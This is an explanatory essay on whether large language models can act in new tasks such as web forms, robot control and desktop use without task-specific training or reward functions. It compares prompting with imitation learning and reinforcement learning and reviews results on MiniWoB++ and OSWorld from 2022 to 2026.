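# Can large language models make decisions in new tasks without task-specific training or reward functions?

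## What it means to decide without task-specific training

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. People mostly use these models to write and answer questions, but the models can also choose actions. Software describes a situation to the model in text, the model produces a line such as "click the Submit button", and the software carries out that action. Before language models were used this way, researchers who wanted a program to use a web page, play a game or control a robot arm usually trained a separate system for the job, either on recordings of experts or by trial and error with a score as feedback. Whether a language model can do without that training depends on what it has already learned from text and on how much help the people running the test still provide.

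### One web form, solved three ways

Filling in a web form is a small sequential decision problem. Suppose the form has a name field, a menu of countries and a Submit button, and the instruction is "Register Ana Ruiz from Portugal". This instruction is the goal, $g$. At each step $t$, the agent (the program that acts) receives an observation $o_t$, the page's HTML code, and picks an action $a_t$, such as clicking an element or typing some characters. The page then changes, and the agent receives the next observation. The history, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, is what the agent has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$ that gives each possible next action a probability. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a policy like this one "goal-conditioned" because it takes the goal as an input. A good policy for the form clicks Submit only after entering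 the name and selecting Portugal.

Imitation learning fits the policy to recordings of an expert. Someone fills in the form $n$ times while a program logs every observation and action. The simplest method, behavior cloning, then treats the matter as a prediction problem. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse the version with a logarithmic loss, which for the form reads

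$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t^{i}\mid h_t^{i}, g^{i}).$$

Training lowers this number by raising the probability of whatever the expert did at each point, so nobody has to define success. But errors can compound. A policy that clicks the wrong element lands on a page that no demonstration contains, and its next choice is likely to be worse. In the standard analysis, where every step can earn reward, the shortfall against the expert can grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues proved that, with the logarithmic loss, the shortfall grows only linearly if the expert is deterministic, the same rule applies at every step, and the class of policies includes the expert's. Under these conditions, it does not grow with length at all when the total reward stays within a fixed range, as with a form that either goes through correctly or doesn't. Imitation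 can therefore work on long tasks, but it still requires demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the expert with a reward function $R(s_t, a_t)$, a formula or program that scores an action in a state $s_t$ of the environment. The aim is the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

For the form, $R$ could be 1 on the step that submits the right entries and 0 on every other step. Someone has to write the program that checks those entries. The agent also has to succeed by chance before it has any reward to learn from. If the form takes five correct actions in a fixed order, and the page offers twenty possible actions at each step, an agent choosing at random succeeds about once in 3.2 million attempts. Designers can add partial rewards, say for typing the name, but each needs more code written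 for this form.

Prompting leaves the model's weights, $\theta$, as they are. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, set it out in the same terms as RL: the prompt holds a description of the task and the history of the episode, and software reads the model's output tokens as an action. If the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_K$ spell out action $a_t$, the policy is just the model's own distribution over text,

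$$\pi(a_t\mid h_t,g)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_\theta(x_k\mid c,g,h_t,x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}),$$

where $c$ is any fixed text that the experimenters add. If $c$ holds only instructions, researchers speak of a zero-shot test; if it also holds a few worked examples, of a few-shot one. Nothing in the formula is fitted to the form. The software around the model, its harness, passes in the HTML, keeps the history and performs the clicks. When the model names a button that the page does not have, the harness must reject the action or map it to the nearest one allowed.

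The methods differ in what they need for a second form, perhaps one for car insurance. If the trained policies do not carry over to it, imitation learning needs new demonstrations and a new training run, and RL needs a new checking program and a new round of practice. Prompting needs a new instruction and possibly a few examples. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, claimed this advantage for simple web tasks, where earlier agents had needed expert data and a reward function for every task. Prompting still requires the harness, and someone still has to choose the control interface, meaning the kind of command that the model may give. That choice affects how hard the task is, because "Select Portugal" is an easier command to get right than a mouse movement in pixels.

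### Claims that people run together

Suppose the prompted model registers Ana Ruiz correctly. It had *no training on this task* if its weights never changed in response to this form. There was *no reward function for this task* if nobody wrote a program to score attempts. The model had *no training on tasks of this kind* if it never practiced on web forms or similar exercises at any stage. People often make all three claims when they have evidence for only some of them.

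Behavior cloning on the form itself uses no reward function, but it is training on the task. A model trained with RL on ten thousand other forms has not been trained on this one, but it has had a lot of training on similar tasks. This is now common because AI companies train their models on computer use. A model that can retry until a checker reports success has not been trained on the form either, but someone had to write the checker. A program that returns 1 for a correct form and 0 for a wrong one is effectively a reward function, except that its output guides the next attempt instead of updating the model's weights.

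For a firm that wants a form filled in cheaply, it is enough that the model needs no data or training for that particular form. The stronger scientific claim, that general knowledge from text is sufficient for deciding what to do, is supported only if the model was never trained on that kind of task, which is also the hardest thing for an outsider to establish.

### Why pretraining might be enough

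Klissarov and colleagues hypothesize that a language model without fine-tuning can solve such tasks to the extent that it already has information about them, such as which actions are good. This is plausible for web forms, because help pages and manuals describe how to fill them in, and the source code of many pages shows which label belongs to which field.

The training objective supports the same view. Pretraining minimises the negative log-probability of the next token, which is the behavior-cloning loss above with tokens in place of actions, and Foster and colleagues note that one can study language modelling as imitation learning. On this view, a prompted model has learned from an enormous number of demonstrations, mostly by people who were writing rather than acting. One would expect it to decide well in tasks where acting resembles writing, and worse in others.

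Klissarov and colleagues' experiments from October 2024 fit that expectation fairly well. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o examples, had it reason and criticize its own answer, and then let it act directly. On a hard subset of simple web tasks, it matched an agent that RL had trained on rewards derived from a language model. It did poorly in the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The researchers also showed the model an observation and an action and asked which of two candidate next observations was the real one. It did relatively poorly on this test, where guessing scores 50%. That may partly explain its poor results on the tasks, although the researchers attribute the Wordle result to something else. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the scores themselves.

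Pretraining may also help less directly. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. One worked example of filling in a form might show the model that menus need two clicks, or only that the harness expects the element's name in quotation marks. The first is much more help than the second, but a few-shot score alone does not show which one the example provided.

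### Running any program is not choosing well

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that a language model with an external memory can simulate any algorithm. On its own, a model that reads inputs of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans added a store of named strings and a loop that fetches a prompt from the store, sends it to the model, extracts assignments from the reply by simple pattern matching, and stores them. The prompts encoded a universal Turing machine (a minimal computer that can imitate any other) with 15 states and 2 symbols. Under one of its rules, for example, a machine in state A that reads a 0 writes 0, moves right and goes to state B. Schuurmans completed the proof by checking that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, gave the right reply in all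 29 possible cases.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) conceded that the pattern matching used in earlier work had done part of the computing, and they removed it. Under one fixed prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system that reads from the front of a string and writes at its end.

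The theorem implies that some prompt will make the model execute a correct form-filling program, but someone has to write that program. The program is then the policy, and the model only runs it, as a laptop would. The theorem therefore doesn't show how well the model would fill in a form when given an instruction such as "Register Ana Ruiz from Portugal". Schuurmans reported that the model's behaviour was brittle and that he could not get it to handle if-then-else statements reliably, so he rewrote the prompts to avoid them.

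Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, showed that even untrained networks can be computationally universal. They froze networks with random weights and trained a codebook, which translates between the symbols of a universal system and the network's inputs and outputs, until all 1,857 rules were reproduced correctly. Such a network would still be useless for filling in a web form, so universality does not imply competence at a task. On their account, training improves "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour, but adds nothing to what a model can compute in principle.

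Lewandowski and colleagues also draw a conclusion in favour of language models. If every computable behaviour has some prompt, a failed test shows that nobody found the right prompt, not that the model has an inherent limit. This is right in principle, and one bad score doesn't prove that a task is impossible. But finding the prompt can take most of the effort. They found their own prompt for Meta's Llama 4 through an automated search that used feedback on the rules the model had got wrong. A similar search for the web form would need many attempts and a signal showing whether each one worked, so it would be hard to call the result free of task-specific help.

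### Three systems from 2022

Before these proofs appeared, researchers had already tested the question in practice. In January 2022 Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for plans to do household tasks such as "make breakfast" in VirtualHome, a simulated home. Human raters judged 78% of the plans correct, against 70% for plans that people had written in the simulator's restricted vocabulary. But only 8% of GPT-3's plans would run, because a step like "microwave the chocolate milk" may not match anything the simulator recognises. Huang and colleagues therefore had another language model replace each step with the most similar of 47,522 permitted ones, and fed the replacement back before GPT-3 wrote the next step. They also chose a better example for each prompt. With these changes, 73% of the plans would run, but the share judged correct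 fell to 66%. When they fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 on VirtualHome data, 66% of its plans would run and 65% were judged correct. Prompting therefore did about as well as fine-tuning, though the models compared differed in size.

Despite the title, every prompt in this experiment contained a worked example. In the final method, this example was the closest match among 204 tasks that people had already annotated. The model wrote its plan without ever observing the house, so it falls short of a policy in the sense above. Huang and colleagues also assumed a controller that could carry out steps like "grab cup". They allowed only one plan per task, because repeated trial and error would amount to probing the environment for privileged information.

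SayCan, a Google system from the same year, put a language model in charge of a real robot. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, start from the problem that a model asked for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner the robot doesn't have. So the model never writes freely. It scores a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and the robot performs the skill $k$ with the highest product

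$$p_{\text{LM}}(k \mid \text{instruction, steps so far}) \times p(\text{success} \mid s, k).$$

The language model supplies the left-hand factor. The right-hand factor is a value function, learned by RL, that estimates whether the skill will work from the current state $s$. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the instruction 74% of the time. Without the value function, it chose a correct sequence 67% of the time. In a real kitchen, the full system planned correctly for 81% of instructions and completed 60%, so the robot failed to carry out a correct plan for about a fifth of them.

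SayCan was not trained on those 101 instructions, but it relied on 68,000 demonstrations that operators recorded by remote control over 11 months with ten robots. It also relied on reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward for each successful skill. The language model divided each request into steps. Specialist systems, meaning those trained or built for one task or one family of tasks, produced the movements and assessed what was feasible.

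DeepMind took the opposite route to generality with Gato. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network of 1.2 billion parameters on data from 604 tasks, including Atari games and block stacking with a robot arm. They used a language model's architecture and the logarithmic loss above, counted only over text and action tokens. Gato reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. Its training used no reward function directly, but rewards had shaped the data. Most of the data came from specialist RL agents, and Reed and colleagues kept only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return.

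Gato's developers wanted to teach it unfamiliar tasks by putting a demonstration in its prompt, but its context of 1,024 tokens was too short, so they fine-tuned its weights instead. In one test, a robot arm that had only practised stacking red blocks on blue ones had to stack blue on green. After fine-tuning on 500 new demonstrations, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a policy trained on those demonstrations alone. Broad training made the new task much easier to learn, but Gato still needed task-specific training, and on a held-out Atari boxing game the broad training brought no benefit.

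### What to ask of a result

A success rate alone leaves out most of what separates these systems. Readers need to know which specialist the prompted model is compared with, and whether that specialist is the best available for the task or merely a convenient one. They also need to know what task-specific help the model still had: examples, hand-made commands, success signals, retries, or privileged state, meaning exact facts from a simulator (such as every object's position) that a real robot would have to infer from its sensors. The result should come with a date, a model name and a description of the harness, because stronger models have since replaced those that produced scores in 2022 or 2024.

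## Simple web tasks: prompting against trained agents on MiniWoB++

Kim and colleagues tested their claim on MiniWoB++, a benchmark of about a hundred miniature web pages. Each page sets one kind of task, such as ticking the right boxes, forwarding an email or booking a flight, and the software varies the names, numbers and layouts across attempts. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) describes each page as 160 by 210 pixels and says the agent earns a positive reward only if it completes the whole task. Every task therefore comes with a program that checks the result. Agents trained with RL learn from that program's output, whereas Kim and colleagues used it only to count successes.

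Agents on this benchmark also differ in how they control the browser. In *Cracking the Code of Action*, an agent chooses one of four mouse actions and one of 1,024 screen positions, or 4,096 options at every step. Kim and colleagues' agent reads the HTML, not the rendered page, and names an element to click or some text to type, so it doesn't have to locate anything on the screen.

### From a plan to a command

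In Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), the model writes an answer, looks for faults in it and then writes a better one. For example, one instruction is to find an email from Clarinda and reply with the text "Vel id at." The prompt describes the permitted commands and includes a few solved examples. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, first writes a plan to open Clarinda's email, click the reply button, click the text box, type the reply and click send. The harness then prompts it to find problems with the plan and write an improved one. One round of criticism and revision was enough for most tasks.

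The agent carries out the plan one command at a time. After the three clicks, the model proposed typing "Vel id at", without the final full stop. The harness then prompted it to reconsider the command in light of the current page, and the model restored the full stop. This step is mainly meant to turn a loose description, such as "the email from Bob", into a specific element of the HTML.

Finally, the harness checks the command against a set of regular expressions, patterns that define the exact form a command may take. If the command matches none of them, the harness prompts for a corrected version, up to three times. The attempt fails if the command still cannot run.

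Kim and colleagues call these three parts task grounding, state grounding and agent grounding. Only task grounding includes a written critique, while in the other two the model rewrites the command without first explaining what was wrong with it.

### The comparison with specialists

The evaluation covered 55 tasks and used models that OpenAI offered between January and March 2023, mainly GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 for some tasks. Each prompt contained two or three solved examples of the task, although the paper's appendix gives an average below two.

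One of the specialists, WebN-T5-3B, is also a language model, but its developers fine-tuned it on 12,000 demonstrations. The other, CC-Net, combined imitation learning from 2.4 million demonstrations with RL on the benchmark's rewards. Recording those demonstrations, roughly 23,000 for each of 104 tasks, took 77 people about 6,300 hours. CC-Net needed both kinds of training. On an email-forwarding task, it succeeded 0% of the time when trained with either method alone and 100% when trained with both. Presumably, the demonstrations bring the agent close enough to success that it can earn rewards during RL.

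Kim and colleagues reported that RCI scored 41% higher than WebN-T5-3B, by which they evidently meant 41 percentage points. Their per-task results, averaged over the 51 tasks that all the systems attempted, are about 52% for WebN-T5-3B, 90% for RCI with GPT-3.5, 94% for RCI when GPT-4 takes over some tasks, and 96% for CC-Net. It was striking in early 2023 that a model given a couple of examples per task could come close to CC-Net, a specialist trained on thousands of times more data, and far outscore WebN-T5-3B, a fine-tuned language model.

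Kim and colleagues also claim that RCI beat CC-Net by 6%, but this was a restricted version of CC-Net. In some tasks the full CC-Net types by choosing from a fixed list of texts, while RCI has to write the text itself, so they preferred to compare RCI with a CC-Net that had no list. This is reasonable for judging how each method would cope with a new form, because nobody would have prepared a list of answers for it. But the full version is the right comparison for judging whether prompting matches the best specialist on these tasks, and it was still slightly ahead of RCI on the tasks they shared.

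The choice of tasks also affects the ranking. Kim and colleagues added some tasks, including a command-line exercise called terminal, because CC-Net had done badly on them. With terminal and two other tasks that WebN-T5-3B had not attempted, CC-Net's average falls to about 94%, level with RCI using GPT-4. The individual results differ much more than these averages do:

| Task | RCI with GPT-3.5 | WebN-T5-3B | CC-Net (full) |
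|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal: delete a file by typing commands | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Find and select items in a scrolling list | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Find a link behind one of several tabs | 74% | 18% | 98% |
| Choose a word from autocomplete suggestions | 58% | 22% | 100% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 56% | 48% | 83% |
| Count shapes in a picture | 40% | 41% | 85% |
| Guess a number from 0 to 9 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
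| Choose a date from a calendar | not tested | 0% | 97% |

### What made it work, and where it failed

To test the parts of RCI, Kim and colleagues removed them one at a time on nine tasks of varying difficulty. Each removal reduced overall success by about the same amount. On the easier tasks, though, success dropped by 60% without the step that fits a command to the permitted patterns. The model often chose a suitable action but did not write it in a form that the software accepted. The planning test removed the whole plan, not just its critique, so it doesn't show how much the critique contributed.

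Kim and colleagues also tested different models. The original GPT-3, which had only been trained to predict text, did poorly on these tasks. InstructGPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, did better. Kim and colleagues thought GPT-3 could interpret HTML and the command patterns well enough, and they suggested that more elaborate prompts might have helped it. Still, the success of these "pretrained" models depended partly on instruction training, which was not specific to web forms, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows.

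In the number-guessing task, the page asks for a number from 0 to 9 and gives feedback after each guess. If the feedback is "higher" or "lower", halving the range finds the number in at most four guesses. GPT-3.5 instead planned to type 0, then 1, then 2 and so on, without using the feedback. Each guess takes several commands, so the plan ran to more than 50 steps, and the agent would depart from it partway through and fail.

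In tic-tac-toe, the agent didn't block an opponent who was one move from winning, and it pursued lines the opponent had already closed, so it was not looking ahead. It failed at counting shapes because the page draws them as a picture and the agent had only the HTML, so it couldn't see them. This task is hard even for people who can see the shapes. *CAAP* (2024), which describes an agent that works from screen images, lists people at 82% on it, slightly below CC-Net.

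The GPT-4 column repeats the GPT-3.5 score exactly for all three tasks. GPT-4 ran only some of the tasks, so the matching scores are probably not separate results and don't show that the stronger model failed too.

### The help that remained

The claim of Kim and colleagues holds in the sense that no reward function guided the agent and nobody updated the model's weights for these tasks. However, the examples showed how the page behaves as well as the format. For a task with nested menus, they included comments explaining that the mouse has to hover over a menu item to expand it. Without those comments, an agent would have to discover this or already know it.

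The command patterns were hand-written, but the same set was used for every task, so they are closer to a general control interface than to task-specific help. An adjustment to one dialog-box task is harder to defend. The instruction was to click the button labelled "x". The plan correctly named the close button, but the step that fits commands to the page changed this to the OK button. The researchers switched that step off for this task alone, which they knew to do only because they had seen it fail.

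Kim and colleagues also left out five tasks that WebN-T5-3B's developers had used, because the HTML was too long for the models of the time. Three involved choosing a date, one involved booking a flight and one used a pie-shaped menu. CC-Net scored between 87% and 99% on each of the five. In the results collected in *CAAP*, WebGUM, a fine-tuned specialist, scored 98% on the flight task and 100% on the date tasks. The context limit was a real constraint, but it removed tasks on which specialists did well. In the email and social-media tasks, they cut the number of messages or posts to between three and six. Tasks that need dragging or copying and pasting were also missing.

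Agents also got help from the HTML itself. In *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) checked 13 tasks that should require moving between screens. In five of them, the HTML already contained material that a user would see only after clicking, such as the contents of a closed tab. An agent reading that code can skip the exploration the task is meant to test. Access to this hidden content resembles access to privileged state in a simulator, although a real web page may well expose the same information.

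### Self-critique without an answer key

Kim and colleagues separately tested whether language models can correct themselves, using eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions. GPT-3.5 answered each question, then criticized and revised its answer up to twice. Its score rose on all eight sets. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it rose from 78.0% to 85.4%.

In these tests, however, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the correct one. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that revision spoils. The final accuracy is then

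$$A_{\text{signal}} = p + (1-p)f \qquad\text{or}\qquad A_{\text{no signal}} = p(1-b) + (1-p)f,$$

depending on whether the loop has access to the truth. With the signal, the score cannot fall, because the model never gets a chance to spoil a right answer. Without it, revision helps only if $(1-p)f > pb$. A model that is already right most of the time has many answers to spoil and few to fix.

When the researchers removed the signal, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 72.8%, five points below its starting score. If revision corrected the same share of wrong answers in both tests, it corrected about a third of them and made about a sixth of the right answers wrong. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA dropped from 64.6% to 46.1%. On seven of the eight datasets, accuracy ended below that of the plain answer, sometimes only slightly, and on the eighth it barely changed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model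 finding fault with correct answers.

StrategyQA shows how much information the signal can provide. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. The score on this set rose by 13 points with the signal, more than on any other set, but stayed at about 49% without it.

The results on web tasks still stand, because the agent did well without access to the correct answers, but this evidence affects how to explain them. Two of RCI's three revisions gave the model new information, either the current page or the fact that a command matched none of the patterns. Only the critique of the plan relied on the model's own judgement, and the experiments never isolated its effect. The gains are therefore weak evidence for self-correction and better evidence that checking an action against the page and the command format helps.

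### No examples, but several attempts

Li and colleagues at Google used no solved examples. They gave the PaLM 2 model the same instructions for every task and tested it on 43 MiniWoB++ tasks, with 25 variants of each. They also hid any content that a user would have to click to see. The model listed every action it could take on the current screen, and the harness carried them all out before calling the model again. Compared with choosing one action at a time, this cut the number of planning calls from 234 to 24 for successful first attempts at one task with many checkboxes.

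The agent succeeded 96.4% of the time on its first attempt at the ten tasks that need a single action, and 94.0% of the time on the 20 tasks that need several actions on one screen. The only single-action task that caused trouble asked for a click on a particular type of widget, and the first-attempt score there was 64%. When the instruction said "text", the checker did not accept an ordinary text field or text area. The model failed because it didn't know this convention, which a single example would have made clear, rather than because it didn't know how to use a web page.

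Tasks that spanned several screens were harder. On the 11 that other systems had also attempted, PaLM 2's first-try success rate was 73.5%, compared with 85.8% for RCI and 97.2% for CC-Net. RCI had examples and the more revealing HTML, and it used a different model, so the gap between RCI and PaLM 2 doesn't measure the value of examples alone.

Li and colleagues then let the agent try again. After a failure, they gave the model its list of actions, told it that these actions had not achieved the goal, and asked it for the earliest mistake and a replacement action. On the next attempt, the harness repeated the actions before that point, carried out the replacement, and let the model continue. If clicking an element had failed before, the harness removed that element's identifier so that the model couldn't choose it again. With up to five attempts, the score on the 11 tasks rose to 87.3%. On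 a search-engine task, it rose from 20% to 72%.

The improvement is real, but it depends on the harness detecting failed attempts, and for many failures only the benchmark's own checker can do this. The agent also retries the same variant of the task, so it can rule out wrong options. An assistant ordering a laptop or sending an email often has neither advantage, because its first attempt may already have taken effect. For a new task with no checker, 73.5% is the more relevant figure.

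The experiment also gives some idea of how much RCI had benefited from shortened social-media pages. When the task was to act on all of one person's posts, Li and colleagues' agent succeeded 80% of the time on pages with fewer than ten posts, but only 40% of the time on pages with ten or more.

### Scores since 2025

Newer models score lower on MiniWoB++ than these 2023 results would suggest. In August 2025, jaiswala posted scores in *new-results* of 71.5% for GPT-5, 71.0% for the smaller GPT-5-mini and 70.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet, each with a standard error of 1.8 points. The harness gave the models a text description of the page and no screenshot. According to the entries, the agent was neither specific to the benchmark nor tuned for it.

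An average over a broader range of tasks partly measures what the harness lets the model see and do, so a lower score does not show that models had become worse at using web pages. Kim and colleagues had selected tasks that suited an agent reading HTML, and supplied examples for each. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) lists a broader selection, including drawing a circle, bisecting an angle, dragging a cube and setting a colour wheel. A model that receives only text cannot see an angle drawn on the page. CC-Net, which trained on such tasks, scored at least 97% on six of the seven dragging tasks in the 2023 comparison.

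Changing the harness can move a score by nearly 20 points. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models only screenshots and had them click, type and drag. It used BrowserGym, shared test software that makes comparisons between web agents more reliable, according to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*. On MiniWoB++, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 71.7%, about the same as with text, and GPT-5 scored 52.3%. In a separate test of pointing at a described item on a screen, GPT-5 was right only 26.4% of the time, against 85.1% for Claude. GPT-5's lower score on MiniWoB++ may therefore be due more to trouble aiming the mouse than to trouble deciding what to click.

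Srivastava and colleagues also fine-tuned open models on short tasks from other web pages and then applied RL. This raised the MiniWoB++ score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 12.5% to 36.3%, and that of a 72-billion-parameter model from 53.9% to 59.2%. Training on similar pages evidently helps, especially for a small model. A recent commercial model's good score may therefore reflect such training as well as general knowledge.

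The figures from 2026 are patchy. Wizwand's *Web-based Interaction on MiniWoB*, a ranking compiled from published results, placed Gemini 3 Pro first in April, with 74.7%. In October, *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) reported 53.1% and 55.4% for agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in which small trained components chose some actions to save time. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models could do with a good harness.

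They also don't show whether current models can do the tasks that RCI did poorly on, because an average of 75% is compatible with either answer. On choosing a word from autocomplete suggestions, where RCI scored 58%, the agent of Li and colleagues had already reached 72% on the first attempt and 96% within three in 2023. Small models still struggled with number guessing in 2024, when the agents in *Interactive Evolution*, built on Meta's LLaMA-2, scored no higher than 10% even after training on the benchmark's tasks. Models that accept images at least no longer face the obvious obstacle to counting shapes.

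A high score on MiniWoB++ would be a poor guide to performance on full websites. With the same screenshot harness, the untrained 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5 VL, slightly outscored GPT-5 on MiniWoB++. But on WebArena, where tasks take many steps on realistic sites, Srivastava and colleagues found that Qwen completed 15.7% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 34.1%.

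## Real desktops and websites, and how current models are trained for them

MiniWoB++ gives an agent one small page at a time. On a real desktop, the agent also has to find the right program, deal with windows that are already open and sometimes carry information from one program to another. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this, with 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system. The programs include the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, an email client and an image editor, and 101 tasks need more than one program.

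### How OSWorld sets and scores a task

One task is to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the browser. A configuration file starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can reset to a saved state. The software then downloads any files the task needs and opens the relevant windows, so the agent often starts in the middle of someone's work. At each step, the agent receives the instruction and either a screenshot, a text list of the items on the screen (the accessibility tree), or both. It responds with Python code that clicks on a pixel, types text or presses keys. The attempt ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the 2024 tests.

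A script then inspects the computer. For the cookie task, one function fetches the browser's cookie data and another checks that nothing from Amazon remains. The score is usually 1 or 0, but some tasks give fractions for partial success. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for instance because they require a feature that the program no longer has. The agent scores on these only by declaring failure. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions and spent about two hours per task writing and testing the check.

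Xie and colleagues formally define the check as a reward function, $R: S \times A \to [0,1]$, which is what reinforcement learning requires. The agent never learns its score during a test, so the check doesn't help it. But a developer can use the same scripts for training, and Xie and colleagues also offer the environment for that purpose.

The human baseline comes from computer science students who had basic computer skills but hadn't used these programs or seen the tasks. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. Someone who uses LibreOffice every day would presumably do better. On 100 tasks from WebArena, which only covers websites, people tested in the same way completed 88%, with a median time of 35 seconds. WebArena agents are also limited to a set of browsing commands that leaves out right-clicks, for example, while OSWorld agents can use the full mouse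 and keyboard.

### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

In April 2024 the best result was 12.24%, from GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree. With screenshots alone, no model scored above 5.8%. On tasks that needed several programs, every model scored below 8%, while the students did about as well on these as on other tasks. Worked examples had helped a lot on simple web pages but did not help here. When Xie and colleagues put pairs of observations and actions in the prompt, the score with screenshots was 2.79%. They attribute this result partly to the prompt leaving out the history of the episode. They chose a zero-shot prompt with the three most recent observations and actions.

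Most later scores are for OSWorld-Verified, a version of OSWorld with corrected tasks and checks. DevStyler reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the human baseline in March 2026 with 75.0%, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. By June, according to R&D World (2026), GPT-5.5 had reached 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 85.0%. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking, listed Fable 5 at 86.0% without the accessibility tree. A system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent led the full ranking with 90.2%.

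Fable 5 was allowed 100 steps and GPT-4 only 15, but Xie and colleagues thought 15 steps were enough for most tasks, so most of the rise in scores presumably comes from the models. The test setup can still change a score drastically. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6%, while OpenAI reported 47.3% for the same model.

OSWorld's tasks are short, and scores near 90% leave little room to measure further progress. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) therefore has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's rules, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and get the employee's details from an older report. While it works, a new email can arrive that changes what it should claim.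 The scripts check an average of 27 points per task and give a partial score and a strict one, which counts only tasks with every point right.

In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of these tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. XLANG Lab found that agents forgot a required file format, missed a message that arrived halfway through a task, or submitted work without checking it. They seldom failed at clicking or coding. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

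Length is only part of the difficulty. Only 11% of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour were easy for the agents. In one task, a travel site shows a pop-up that drifts across the screen. The agent sees the close button in its screenshot and correctly decides to click it, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. The agent fails because it looks at the screen too rarely, which more knowledge of websites wouldn't fix.

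Partial scores had risen well above 54.8% by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 77.9%, but that score isn't comparable with the others because, according to OpenAI, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. The changes raised the scores of two older models. Tabbit gives Anthropic's own scores as 75.4% for Opus 5 and 72.9% for Fable 5, while Yutori lists 70.6% and 66.1%. If Fable 5.1 gained as much from the changes, its comparable score would be between 71% and 73%, about level with GPT-6 Astra.

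None of these percentages is a share of tasks completed. In June, a partial score of 55% corresponded to a completion rate of 21%, and the relation may differ for newer models.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, described in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and *Claude Fable 5.2*. Google introduced its model in late October, and OpenAI lists better computer use among its improvements. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work rather than a benchmark. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

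### Agents trained for the screen

The specialists in this field are open models such as UI-TARS and OpenCUA, whose developers train them on screen recordings and action traces. This is largely imitation learning again, with screenshots in place of HTML and mouse positions in place of named buttons. GUI-Owl-1.5 and EvoCUA are newer screen-control agents, and both have small versions with 8 billion parameters. Wizwand's ranking and its companion, Wizwand's *Computer Use on OpenComputer*, compare them with general models on two benchmarks in May 2026:

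| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion parameters | 56.2% | 32.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5, 8 billion (screen control) | 52.3% | 5.7% |
| EvoCUA, 8 billion (screen control) | 46.1% | 10.9% |
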